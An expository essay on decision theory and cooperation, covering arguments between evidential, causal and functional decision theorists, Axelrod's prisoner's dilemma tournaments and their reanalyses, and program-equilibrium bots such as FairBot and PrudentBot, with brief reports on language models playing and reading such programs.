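In *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (2020), Ahmed replies that Wells has not described a single decision problem in which his claim is true. Ahmed extracts four possible problems from the story, and in each, followers of EDT do at least as well as followers of CDT. He also offers a case in which followers of CDT have the same opportunities as followers of EDT and end up poorer. According to Weatherson, one of Ahmed's complaints is that the two agents are in different positions at the first stage, because each knows which theory she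 will use at the second. The follower of EDT expects to pay for the box if she looks, so she is choosing between average losses of $1,000 and $2,000, while the follower of CDT is choosing between a gain of $1,000 and a loss of $1,000.

Followers of CDT and EDT do have different expectations, but the difference comes from EDT itself. It would be odd to excuse a theory because its followers can foresee what it will make them do. Weatherson adds that expectations also differ in the original argument against CDT. In Newcomb's problem, a follower of CDT expects an empty box and a follower of EDT expects a full one. If different expectations make a comparison unfair, the comparison used against CDT is unfair too.

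Weatherson's own case avoids the complaint. A player sees a coin toss and says "Up" or "Down", and a demon that can predict her strategy then guesses how the coin landed. After heads, Up pays 40 if the demon guesses heads and 400 if it guesses tails, while Down pays nothing. After tails, Up pays 40 if the demon guesses heads and 28 if it guesses tails, while Down pays 0 if it guesses heads and 44 if it guesses tails. Everybody says Up after heads. After tails, a follower of EDT says Down, because a demon that foresees this will guess tails and she will get 44. Her answer always shows the demon how the coin landed, so she gets 40 after heads and 44 after tails, an average of 42.

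Versions of CDT differ on what the player should do here. Weatherson picks one that the philosopher Dmitri Gallow defends, on which the player says Up after tails as well. The demon then learns nothing and has to guess at random. The player gets 40, 400, 40 or 28 with equal probability, an average of 127.

Gallow's theory has the higher average in this case, but Weatherson uses the case against all such arguments. The theories disagree only about what to say after tails, and the prize of 400 is available only after heads. Lowering that prize below 60 would give EDT the higher average without changing either theory's advice, because neither takes the prize into account after tails. Weatherson concludes that followers of EDT can't consistently rely on "Why ain'cha rich?" while keeping their theory.

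### Selling boxes to a follower of CDT

In Newcomb's problem, the two-boxer still leaves with some money. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) look for a case in which a follower of causal decision theory (CDT) hands over her money even though she could decline and lose nothing.

A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may take one of them or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take. Her predictions are right 75% of the time, and the buyer knows this. Whichever box he buys therefore has a 25% chance of containing $3, so he loses 25 cents on average:

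0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25.

Under EDT, he should buy nothing. A follower of CDT reasons that his choice can't change what is in the boxes. Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be his credences that the seller predicted box 1, box 2 and no purchase. Box 1 is full with probability p₂ + p₀ and box 2 with probability p₁ + p₀. These probabilities sum to 1 + p₀, so at least one is 50% or more. Under CDT, that box has an expected value of at least $1.50, and buying it has an expected gain of at least 50 cents.

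Oesterheld and Conitzer then add an earlier offer. The sale is on Tuesday, and the seller has already made her prediction. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale if the buyer pays her 20 cents. He knows that he will buy a box on Tuesday if he can, and on Monday he treats that purchase like any other future event. He expects to lose 25 cents on it, so he pays the 20 cents, even though he could have kept all his money by refusing both offers.

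The seller needs to predict the buyer's choice only slightly better than chance, which weakens the objection a defender of CDT might raise that no one could predict it well enough. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. A follower of CDT still thinks that one box is worth at least $1.05, but the box he buys is worth 94.5 cents on average. People are usually at least that predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that had played 2.2 million rounds of rock-paper-scissors and won 61% more often than it lost.

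The buyer could toss a coin that the seller can't predict. He would then make money from the original offer, but CDT never requires him to toss it, because it rates a random choice no higher than the better of the two boxes. The seller could also change the game so that she empties both boxes before he buys if she sees him take out a coin. Under CDT, he then shouldn't toss it.

One could also revise CDT. Requiring a ratifiable choice doesn't help if the buyer can't randomise, because whichever of the three options he expects to choose, another looks better. Having him follow on Tuesday whatever plan he would have committed to on Monday saves him the 20 cents, but he still buys a box when there is no Monday offer. A more successful revision lets him hold several sets of credences at once and judge each option by the set least favourable to it. He then declines both boxes, because each is probably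 empty on one of the sets, and still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because doing so gains him an extra $1,000 on every set.

A follower of standard CDT can also repeat Lewis's reply. When the seller correctly predicts that a follower of EDT will buy nothing, both boxes contain $3, and the follower of EDT passes up a sure profit of $2. This defence is weaker than it was in Newcomb's problem because, once the buyer has chosen a box, he agrees with the seller that it is probably empty. On Monday he already agrees with her about Tuesday's purchase. He is therefore losing money by his own estimate, and this objection does not assume EDT.

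But the follower of EDT in Wells's game pays $2,000 to stop herself from making a choice that she knows EDT would recommend, much as the buyer pays 20 cents to stop himself from making one that CDT would recommend. Oesterheld and Conitzer admit that EDT can recommend different things at different times, but they think such changes are easier to defend when something happens in between, such as seeing into a box. Seeing the light is such an event, and nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday. That makes CDT's case somewhat worse, but EDT's is still not good.

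### Is there a neutral measure?

So far, "does better" has had at least three meanings. It can mean that people who chose one act won more on average than people who had the same information and chose another. It can mean that a single person would gain by switching to an act, with everything that her act doesn't cause held fixed. Or it can mean that a policy would have been worth adopting before the prediction was made. The table shows which act each measure favours when the predictor is highly accurate. In the second column, the person also sees that both boxes are full.

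| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Smoking lesion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average among people who chose each act | One box | Two boxes | Don't smoke |
| Gain from switching one person's act | Two boxes | Two boxes | Smoke |
| Value of adopting a policy in advance | One box | One box | Smoke |

The three rows show the advice of standard EDT, CDT and FDT, in that order. Each theory's advice scores highest on that theory's own measure.

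In his 2021 blog post *Why ain'cha rich?*, Schwarz traces this to a disagreement about when two people face the same choice. Everyone agrees that a comparison is fair only if they do. For example, the fact that first-class passengers are richer than economy passengers is no argument for flying first class. Ahmed counts two people as facing the same choice if they have the same information. He can therefore deny that EDT does foreseeably worse in the baseball case, where the bettor has heard whether she will win. Schwarz counts them as facing the same choice only if everything outside their control is the same, including the contents of the box. By that standard, two-boxers always end up $1,000 richer. He admits that he can't justify his standard without assuming something like CDT. He thinks Ahmed and the defenders of FDT have the same problem, so "Why ain'cha rich?" always begs the question.

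Oesterheld and Conitzer make a related point about their first case. They call the purchase a loss "in expectation", but the two sides disagree about how to calculate an expectation. EDT's formula gives −25 cents and CDT's gives at least +50 cents. This is one reason they added the Monday offer, in which the loss is certain and can be seen without calculating an average. Such cases are the closest this debate has to neutral evidence. They can show that a theory wastes money its follower could have kept, but not which of the remaining theories is correct.

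### Success-first theories and fair problems

Greene accepts that the measures differ and argues for the third. He describes the choice between them as a choice of independent variable, the thing an experimenter changes to see what happens. If she changes the act and holds the prediction fixed, two-boxing does better. If she changes the decision theory a person uses, early enough for the predictor to respond, theories that recommend one-boxing do better. Greene calls a theory "success-first" if it is meant to do well in experiments of the second kind. His main reason is that it would be strange if rationality, like false beliefs, weak abilities and bad luck, could keep a person from her goals.

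By this standard EDT fails as well, since its followers end up poor when the boxes are transparent. Greene also criticizes earlier success-first theories. David Gauthier proposed following any plan it would have been best to adopt earlier, but didn't say how much earlier, and in Newcomb's problem the answer depends on whether that time was before the prediction. Edward McClennen's version applies only to people who made a resolution, so it doesn't help someone who first hears of the predictor when she sees the boxes. Christopher Meacham proposed that people follow the strategy they would have chosen before they had any evidence, but Greene objects that someone with no evidence has no idea whether the prediction has happened yet. He suggests that FDT might solve this problem because it doesn't depend on time in the same way.

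Schwarz agrees that anyone who could choose her decision theory before the prediction should choose to be a one-boxer. But he says this differs from the choice in Newcomb's problem, where the prediction has already been made. Greene's account has a similar limit. If the predictor made its forecast before a person was born, no theory she adopts can affect it, and Greene says an experiment on such a case would test whatever produced her, not her rationality.

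Anyone who ranks theories by their winnings also has to exclude games that pay people for the theory they hold, as Greene does. Defenders of FDT similarly restrict the comparison to "fair" problems. *Newcomb's Problem*, an online guide connected with introductions to logical decision theory (the family that includes FDT), calls this condition "algorithm-independence". It objects to the old rule that the opaque box is empty for anyone who tosses a coin, since two people who take the same box could then get different amounts just because they decided differently. The guide suggests a predictor that can foresee coin tosses instead.

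Newcomb's problem is fair in the sense that the predictor responds only to which boxes a person will take, but unfair in Wells's sense because the predictor gives only some people a chance at a million. Both sides therefore need to agree on which kind of fairness matters before calling a problem fair can settle whether the winnings count as evidence for a decision theory.

The FDT sense is also hard to state precisely. Schwarz imagines a dinner at which people with a record of endorsing CDT choose from a five-star menu, while people who endorse EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. This is plainly unfair. But suppose the host instead gives the good menu to anyone he predicts would take two boxes in Newcomb's problem. His rule now depends only on a predicted choice, yet it sorts the guests in much the same way. One could exclude this dinner by requiring that the payoffs depend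 only on what people choose in the problem at hand. But that would also exclude the transparent-box problem, where a person who finds an empty box is poor because of what she would have done if it had been full, a choice she never gets to make. To keep the transparent boxes and exclude the dinner, a defender of FDT has to count everything a person would do at any point in the same problem as part of what she chooses. This rule is consistent, but it makes the whole policy the object of choice, which followers of EDT and CDT dispute.

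## What did the repeated prisoner's dilemma tournaments show about cooperation?

A follower of CDT defects in a single prisoner's dilemma, but she may do best by cooperating if the players will meet again, because the other player can respond to her choice on later moves. *The Evolution of Cooperation* (Axelrod 1984) describes two computer tournaments that Axelrod held to find out which rules score highest in such repeated games. Both were won by Tit for Tat, a very simple rule that cooperates on the first move and then copies the other player's previous move. Later tournaments support Axelrod's view that players benefit from returning cooperation for cooperation, but Tit for Tat often loses them, and some of his more specific advice has turned out to be poor.

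### The two tournaments

Axelrod asked game theorists to submit programs for the first tournament and received fourteen. A program could use every earlier move in the current match but not its opponent's code. Each one played 200 moves against every other program, a copy of itself, and Random, which cooperates half the time. On each move, both players got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 5 and the other got 0. Two programs that cooperated throughout a match would therefore get 600 points each, and two that always defected would get 200 each. Axelrod ranked the programs by their total points over all matches.

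Tit for Tat, which the psychologist Anatol Rapoport submitted, came first with an average of 504 points. Axelrod calls a program "nice" if it never defects first, except perhaps in the last few moves. The top eight programs were all nice and averaged between 472 and 504 points, while the best of the others averaged 401.

Axelrod sent out a detailed analysis of these results and invited entries for a second tournament, which drew 62 programs from six countries. He announced that each move would have a 0.346% chance of being the last, so that nobody could plan a safe defection for the end of a match. Anyone could have submitted Tit for Tat, but only Rapoport did, and it won again. Fourteen of the top fifteen programs were nice, compared with one of the bottom fifteen.

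### How can a rule win the tournament without winning a match?

Tit for Tat can't score more than its opponent in any match. If the opponent defects while Tit for Tat cooperates, the opponent goes 5 points ahead. Tit for Tat then defects until the opponent cooperates, and on that move Tit for Tat gets the 5 points back. So the opponent is always either tied with Tit for Tat or 5 points ahead.

*Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) reprints the scores from the first tournament. This Rapoport is Amnon, not Anatol. Most of the programs are named after their authors.

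| Opponent | Tit for Tat's points in the match | Opponent's points in the match | Opponent's average over all matches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Davis | 600 | 600 | 472 |
| Downing | 597 | 597 | 391 |
| Feld | 280 | 285 | 328 |
| Joss | 225 | 230 | 304 |
| Random | 441 | 442 | 276 |

Joss works like Tit for Tat, except that it defects 10% of the time after its opponent has cooperated. Against Tit for Tat, one such defection starts a series of alternating retaliations, and another can lead to constant mutual defection. As a result, both scored very badly in their match, though Joss beat Tit for Tat by 5 points. Joss's defections did similar damage in many of its other matches, and it finished twelfth.

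### Which of Axelrod's lessons do the results support?

Axelrod attributes Tit for Tat's success to four properties. It is nice, it retaliates at once, it forgives after retaliating, and it is clear enough for an opponent to work out how to deal with it.

The tournaments provide good evidence for being nice, at least among entrants like these. However, Axelrod points out that nice programs did well largely because there were enough of them to raise one another's averages. In the first tournament, each of the eight nice programs scored about 600 points in every match against another nice program.

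The case for retaliation comes mainly from the second tournament. A program called Tester defects on the first move. If its opponent ever defects, Tester cooperates once and then plays Tit for Tat. Otherwise it soon starts defecting on every other move. Tit for Two Tats defects only after two defections in a row, so it never retaliates against this pattern. Once the pattern begins, Tit for Two Tats averages 1.5 points a move and Tester averages 4.

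Tester finished only 46th, but programs like it lower the scores of forgiving programs. Axelrod found that Tit for Two Tats would have won the first tournament if anyone had entered it. The biologist John Maynard Smith entered it in the second, and it came 24th. Too little forgiveness also lowered scores. Friedman, which never cooperates again after a single defection, finished seventh of the eight nice programs in the first tournament. Axelrod acknowledges that the best amount of forgiveness depends on the opponents.

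There is much less evidence that clarity helped. In both tournaments, a program's length had no clear relation to its success. Tit for Tat was the simplest entry and won twice, but one program's victories can't show which of its properties was responsible.

### How much depends on the design of the tournament?

Removing one entrant, Downing, would have changed the winner of the first tournament. Downing was designed to estimate how its opponent responds to cooperation and defection, but it began by defecting twice. Tit for Tat scored 597 points against it, while Nydegger, the third-place program, scored 158. Without the matches against Downing, Nydegger averages 509 points and Tit for Tat 498.

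Rapoport and colleagues changed the format instead. They divided the fifteen programs into three groups of five, put the three group winners in a final, and calculated the result for all 756,756 ways of dividing them. Tit for Tat won 11% of these tournaments, while Tideman and Chieruzzi's program, which had come second in the original, won 30%. But nice programs won 99.7% of the tournaments. Most finals were between programs that cooperated almost throughout, so a few points could decide them. For example, Tideman and Chieruzzi's program beats Tit for Tat by 600 points to 595 because it defects on the last two moves. Axelrod's second tournament removed this advantage. The reanalysis therefore weakens the case for Tit for Tat much more than the case for being nice.

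Rapoport and colleagues also ranked the programs by matches won. Tit for Tat came last, with none, and Feld came first with 12, although it had been eleventh on points. In a 2004 competition with 223 programs, those that won more matches tended to have fewer points (a rank correlation of −0.45). Wins matter if one wants to beat other people, but counting them is a strange way to judge a rule for the prisoner's dilemma. No opponent can outscore a program that always defects, and ranking by wins rewards a program as much for lowering its opponent's score by a point as for raising its own by one.

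In the 2004 competition, a team from the University of Southampton exploited the ranking by points. The organizers let people submit several programs, and the team submitted 60. Each began a match with a fixed sequence of moves that identified it to the team's other programs. When two of them met, one then cooperated on every move while the other defected, so the defector got 5 points a move instead of the 3 available from mutual cooperation. Southampton programs took the top three places, and many of the programs that had given up points to them finished near the bottom. The winning strategy was only good for a player supported by dozens of programs that sacrificed their own scores.

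Tit for Tat also does badly with noise, meaning a small chance that a player's move comes out as the opposite of the one intended. If two players both use Tit for Tat and one defects by mistake, they then take turns defecting, and each averages 2.5 points a move instead of 3. Another mistake may restore cooperation or lead to mutual defection. In a long enough match, all four combinations of moves become equally common, and each player averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1) / 4 = 2.25 points, the same as if both chose their moves by tossing a coin. Axelrod suggests that returning only nine-tenths of a tit for a tat might be better, because it would let the retaliation die out.

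In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the original programs running again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Results vary between repetitions because some programs choose partly at random. Tit for Tat won 63% of the repetitions, and a program by Otto Borufsen, which originally came third, won 31%. Borufsen's program resembles Tit for Tat but can break out of alternating retaliation and give up on opponents that seem random or hostile. Knight and colleagues also ran the tournament with every possible combination of up to four newer programs added from a library of 209. Tit for Tat still won most of these tournaments, since nearly all its opponents were the original programs.

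Tit for Tat did less well when the conditions changed more. With a 1% chance of error on each move, Borufsen's program came tenth, above Tit for Tat. When Knight and colleagues entered all 272 programs together without noise, Borufsen's came 16th, the best result for any of the original entries. Eleven of the top 16 had been trained by machine rather than designed by people. The winners cooperated with each other and exploited weaker programs. *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that Tit for Tat never won an earlier tournament of 176 programs, which was repeated 50,000 times. Programs trained against many of the opponents they later meet have an advantage they might not keep elsewhere, but their success counts against Axelrod's advice not to be too clever.

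Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2020), in *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies*, compared programs across thousands of tournaments and found none that did well in every kind. They keep Axelrod's advice to be nice in matches that are long or have no noise, and his advice to reciprocate, with more generosity when there is noise. Unlike him, they recommend being a little envious, allow being clever, and say that a player should adjust to how cooperative the others are.

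The expected length of a match matters too. Let w be the chance that the match continues after each move. With Axelrod's payoffs, a player who always cooperates with Tit for Tat expects a total of 3 / (1 − w) points. A player who alternates between defecting and cooperating expects 5 / (1 − w²), which is more if w is below two thirds. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) describes seven tournaments between standard rules and language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, in which the models made almost 32,000 decisions. The chance of a match ending after each move was 10%, 25% or 75%. At 75%, w is only 0.25, so defecting against Tit for Tat scores more than always cooperating. OpenAI's models generally kept cooperating and did very badly in hostile conditions as a result, while Google's models exploited others more readily.

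### Does cooperation survive in an evolving population?

Axelrod also simulated what would happen if successful programs became more common. He made each program's share of the next generation depend on its average points in the current one. Harrington, the only program in the top fifteen that wasn't nice, grew for about 200 generations by exploiting weaker programs. As those disappeared, it declined, and by the thousandth generation it was extinct. Tit for Tat was then the most common program and still growing.

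The game theorist Binmore, in his review of Axelrod's *The Complexity of Cooperation*, argues that Tit for Tat's success was smaller and more fragile than people suppose. The program ended with only a little more than a sixth of the population. When Bruce Linster varied the starting shares of the same 63 programs, Tit for Tat finished as the most common only about a quarter of the time. Linster also ran simulations that started with all 26 programs with at most two internal states. In these runs, the unforgiving rule that Friedman had submitted usually ended with more than half the population.

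Axelrod's simulation also had no mutation, so no new kind of program could appear. Binmore describes much longer simulations by Probst in which new programs kept arising. Nice programs like Tit for Tat did well at first, but programs that begin by defecting eventually took over. The simplest example, Tat for Tit, defects until its opponent defects too, then cooperates until the opponent defects again. Two copies defect once, then cooperate and earn 3 points each per move. Against a player who always cooperates, Tat for Tit defects forever and earns 5 per move. Cooperation was common in this population even though its members began by defecting. That undermines Axelrod's claim that evolution favors never defecting first, but not his claim that self-interested players can come to cooperate.

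Binmore adds that game theorists had known this second claim since the 1950s. The folk theorem shows that mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium in an indefinitely repeated game, meaning that no player gains if she alone changes her rule. A huge range of other outcomes can also be equilibria, including constant mutual defection. Binmore credits Axelrod with drawing attention to evolution as a way of explaining which equilibrium a population reaches, but he thinks Axelrod relied on simulations where theory would have given better answers.

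### Can a player extort cooperation?

In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson described zero-determinant strategies, which let one player fix a relation between the two players' average scores whatever the other player does. They are named for a determinant that equals zero in the proof. An extortioner's strategy is one example that is easy to check directly. She chooses how likely she is to cooperate based on what happened on the last move. In the table, A is her points on that move minus 1 and B is her opponent's points minus 1, so each shows how much that player gained compared with mutual defection.

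| Last move | A | B | Chance that she cooperates next | Change from her last move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | 22/26 | −4/26 |
| Only she cooperated | −1 | 4 | 13/26 | −13/26 |
| Only her opponent cooperated | 4 | −1 | 7/26 | +7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column counts her previous move as 1 if she cooperated and 0 if she defected. In every row, the change equals (A − 3B) / 26. Over a long match the changes must average out to zero, because her rate of cooperation can't keep rising or falling forever. So A averages three times B. Mutual defection would give each player 1 point a move, and however her opponent plays, her average gain above that is three times his.

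If her opponent always cooperates, she cooperates on 7 of every 11 moves and averages 3.73 points to his 1.91. He can't do better by changing his rule, since any punishment that lowers her score also lowers his.

But two extortioners can't both gain three times as much as the other, so neither gains anything and each averages 1 point a move. An extortioner who meets Tit for Tat also averages 1, because Tit for Tat keeps the two scores nearly equal. Extortion therefore fails in a population where almost everyone uses Tit for Tat, since the Tit for Tat players get 3 points a move from one another. It does better among players who always cooperate, but once extortioners make up more than four ninths of that population, they meet each other so often that they earn less than the cooperators they exploit.

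Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin found that generous zero-determinant strategies can replace extortionate ones in all but the smallest evolving populations. (In a population of two, a player spreads by outscoring the other, however little both earn.) One generous strategy makes the player fall short of 3 points a move, the reward for mutual cooperation, by twice as much as her opponent does. She can never come out ahead over a long match, but two such players get the full 3 points from each other. When Knight and colleagues added Stewart and Plotkin's strategies to Axelrod's second tournament, the generous one came first with 2.83 points a move, and Tit for Tat came fourth with 2.81.

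### Prudence or morality?

These results most directly support a claim about prudence. If a person wants points for herself, expects long matches, and faces opponents who mostly return cooperation, she should return it too. This is a hypothetical imperative, and it doesn't apply if the matches are short or the opponents never retaliate.

Axelrod asks whether Tit for Tat is also a moral rule. The Golden Rule, to treat others as you would like them to treat you, seems to recommend always cooperating. He replies that unconditional cooperation encourages exploiters, who will then exploit other people. People who reciprocate help protect those others, and they ask for no more than they give. This is a reasonable moral argument, but it assumes that the welfare of third parties matters, and the tournament scored each program only by its own points.

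Scoring the two players' combined points would give different results. In a 200-move match against a program that always defects, an unconditional cooperator produces a total of 1,000 points, all for the defector, while Tit for Tat produces 403. Someone who cares about the total in that match will prefer the cooperator, but someone who cares about fairness or the defector's next victim may prefer Tit for Tat. Running more matches could show how many victims there would be, but we would still have to decide how much weight to give them.

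Cooperation between the players can harm other people. Axelrod mentions two firms that keep their prices high because each expects the other to do the same. The firms are successfully cooperating in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and their customers pay higher prices as a result.

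## What changes when players can read each other's decision rules?

Tit for Tat responds to the other player's earlier moves, so it has nothing to respond to in a game played only once. Players can cooperate in a single game if each can tell what rule the other follows. Some of the rules that philosophers and computer scientists have written for this situation cooperate with each other, and defectors can't exploit them. This is good evidence that players benefit from having a cooperative rule that others can read. It is much weaker evidence for EDT or FDT, because a follower of CDT would also choose such a rule if she could do so before anyone read it.

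### Gauthier's constrained maximizer

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier tried to derive part of morality from self-interest. He compared two kinds of people. A straightforward maximizer always chooses the act that serves her best, so she defects in a single prisoner's dilemma. A constrained maximizer cooperates with people who are disposed to cooperate and defects against everyone else. Gauthier claimed that being a constrained maximizer is rational, because people can partly see each other's dispositions and will cooperate only with those they expect to cooperate in return.

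How well they need to see depends on the payoffs. Suppose that both players get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, and that a lone defector gets 3 and her victim 0. Half the population are constrained maximizers. Two of them recognise each other with probability p, and a straightforward maximizer fools one of them with probability q. A constrained maximizer then averages 1 + (p − q)/2 points and a straightforward maximizer averages 1 + q, so constraint pays if p is more than three times q. (Topper's FDT agents, who cooperated only after a signal that the other player was one of them, also needed a fairly reliable signal.)

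Gauthier argued that if it is rational to have the disposition, it is also rational to act on it, and that a rational person will therefore keep a fair agreement even when she would gain more by breaking it.

### Danielson's reciprocal cooperator

Gauthier compares constrained maximizers with agents who never restrain themselves, but not with agents who cooperate in some other way. In *Artificial Morality*, Danielson (1992) wrote such agents as programs and entered them in a tournament of games, including the prisoner's dilemma. The programs could test how the others would respond before choosing.

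His conditional cooperator is close to Gauthier's constrained maximizer, since it cooperates with any program that cooperates with it. His reciprocal cooperator is stricter and cooperates only with programs that would cooperate with a cooperator and defect against a defector. An unconditional cooperator never defects, so the reciprocal cooperator defects against it. With the payoffs above, the programs score as follows.

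| | Against an unconditional cooperator | Against a defector | Against a conditional cooperator | Against a reciprocal cooperator | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unconditional cooperator | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Defector | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.50 |
| Conditional cooperator | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.75 |
| Reciprocal cooperator | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.00 |

The reciprocal cooperator does better than the conditional cooperator only by exploiting unconditional cooperators. If nobody cooperates unconditionally, the two tie. But an unconditional cooperator among conditional cooperators earns as much as they do, so unconditional cooperators can spread by chance, and reciprocal cooperators then have someone to exploit.

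Danielson agrees with Gauthier that constrained agents can do better than amoral ones, and the programs support this. But Gauthier recommends the disposition that does best, and here, awkwardly for him, that disposition exploits players who cooperate unconditionally. Gauthier could reply that no rational person cooperates unconditionally, so there would be nobody to exploit. But then self-interest would give no reason to prefer his constrained maximizer to Danielson's program, and real populations do include very trusting people, such as children. The tests therefore support a rule against cheating people whose cooperation depends on ours, but not a rule against cheating people who would cooperate anyway.

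Self-interest may not single out one way of cooperating either. *Competition among cooperators* (Danielson, 2002) discusses work by Sethi and Somanathan in which many different reciprocal rules survive evolutionary pressure. They conjecture that fewer would survive if the rules had to compete with each other.

### Programs that recognise a copy

If two programs each decide by running the other's code, neither ever reaches a decision, because each has to finish running the other before it can choose.

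In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied a game in which each player submits a program that can read the other's code. In a program equilibrium, neither player could do better by submitting a different program while the other's stays the same. In one such equilibrium, both players submit a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call this program CliqueBot and credit earlier versions to J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee. If your opponent submits CliqueBot, your payoff is 2 if you submit it too and at most 1 if you submit anything else. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, so being able to read code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

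CliqueBot is fragile because it responds to how a program is written rather than what it does. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that adding a comment to one of two copies makes them defect against each other, although comments don't change what a program does. Programmers could give CliqueBot a list of other acceptable programs, but they would have to think of each one in advance.

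### Cooperation by proof

Barasz and colleagues' FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. It looks for a proof in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers that can also express facts about programs. As long as the axioms prove only truths, no opponent can exploit FairBot, because FairBot can't prove that an opponent will cooperate with it if that opponent will actually defect.

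A less obvious result is that FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself. Each one's search seems to depend on the other's finishing first, so one would expect both to fail. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two would do, and all of them first gave the wrong answer or a bad argument for the right one.

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. For any statement S, if the axioms prove "if S is provable, then S is true", then they also prove S. Here, S is the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If S is provable, both searches succeed and both FairBots cooperate, so S is true. The axioms are strong enough to prove this implication from the code alone, so by Löb's theorem they also prove S. Each FairBot therefore finds a proof and cooperates. The two programs don't need to have the same code, since the argument uses only the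 rule that each one follows.

Löb's theorem has a short proof, though the result can seem to follow from too little. The proof uses a self-referential sentence L: "If L is provable, then S is true."

1. Suppose that L is provable. Then the axioms prove "if L is provable, then S is true".
2. Checking a proof of L is a routine calculation, so the axioms also prove "L is provable".
3. Together, these give a proof of S. So if L is provable, S is provable.
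4. We assumed that if S is provable, then S is true. So if L is provable, S is true.
5. But that is exactly what L states, so we have just proved L. L is therefore provable, and S follows by step 4.

How well FairBot does depends on its looking for a proof of cooperation. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, also study a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Two copies of this program defect against each other, by the same kind of argument that shows two FairBots cooperate, even though its rule sounds more generous. Against a FairBot with the same limit on the length of proofs, it cooperates and gets nothing. Duclaux and colleagues prove this by exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere. In their proof system, the exchange turns each program into the other and every proof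 into another of the same length, so the two programs must make opposite choices. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects.

### PrudentBot and its rivals

Against a program that always cooperates, FairBot gets one point less than the 3 it would get by defecting. PrudentBot avoids this loss by cooperating only if it can prove both that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and that the opponent defects against a program that always defects. This makes it much like Danielson's reciprocal cooperator.

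The second proof needs stronger axioms. Showing that FairBot defects against a defector means showing that FairBot's search fails, which requires assuming that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Gödel showed that Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency if it is consistent, so Barasz and colleagues let PrudentBot use that consistency as an extra axiom.

The table shows what the program in each row does against the program in each column.

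| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CooperateBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| DefectBot | Defects | Defects | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| CliqueBot | Defects | Defects | Cooperates with an exact copy | Defects | Defects |
| FairBot | Cooperates | Defects | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
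| PrudentBot | Defects | Defects | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |

Barasz and colleagues consider it an improvement to exploit CooperateBot. They compare CooperateBot to a cold virus, which could mutate and put you in hospital but doesn't. Nobody thinks they owe the virus anything in return. That seems right for viruses, but PrudentBot would also exploit a trusting person, which was the worry about Danielson's program.

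PrudentBot scores at least as well as FairBot against every program in the table, but no program of this kind is best against all opponents. If two such programs ever act differently, some third program will cooperate with the first and defect against the second. For example, TrollBot cooperates only with programs that provably make the mistake of cooperating with DefectBot. One could exclude TrollBot as unfair, much as Greene excludes demons that kill people for their decision theory. Barasz and colleagues doubt that anyone would meet a TrollBot in practice, but they have no formal criterion that rules it out.

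### Programs with limited computing power

The original FairBot searches through proofs of any length, which no real computer can do. Critch limited the search to proofs of at most k characters and showed that two copies still cooperate if k is large enough. A proof about k-character proofs might itself be longer than k characters, but writing down k takes only about log k characters, so the argument fits within the limit when k is large. Critch's result also covers programs with different code and different limits, provided that each cooperates whenever it finds a short enough proof that the other will.

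Such programs are still impractical, because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length. Duclaux and colleagues therefore proved what each program would do instead of running it, and had a computer check the proofs. They then simulated populations of eight programs, including a FairBot with limited proofs. In these simulations, programs that scored above average became more common. A few outcomes between programs depend on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs. Under one answer to that problem, every population they tried ended in full cooperation, and under the other, 95.9% did.

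They also gave the programs only partial information about their opponents. They measured visibility as the share of uncertainty about an opponent's identity that a signal removes. In one set of runs, a program cooperated only if it assigned at least an 80% probability to facing an opponent it would cooperate with. Mutual defection was the only equilibrium outcome at a visibility of 0.47, but every population ended up cooperating at 0.48.

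### Language models that read and write programs

Language models can read code without searching for proofs. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using them as approximate interpreters of each other's policies. But a model can misread a program, so this approach lacks FairBot's guarantee against exploitation.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, measured how well models read such code. They asked models whether each of 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with an unconditional cooperator. The best model they tested, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time, and 84% of the time after the researchers replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings.

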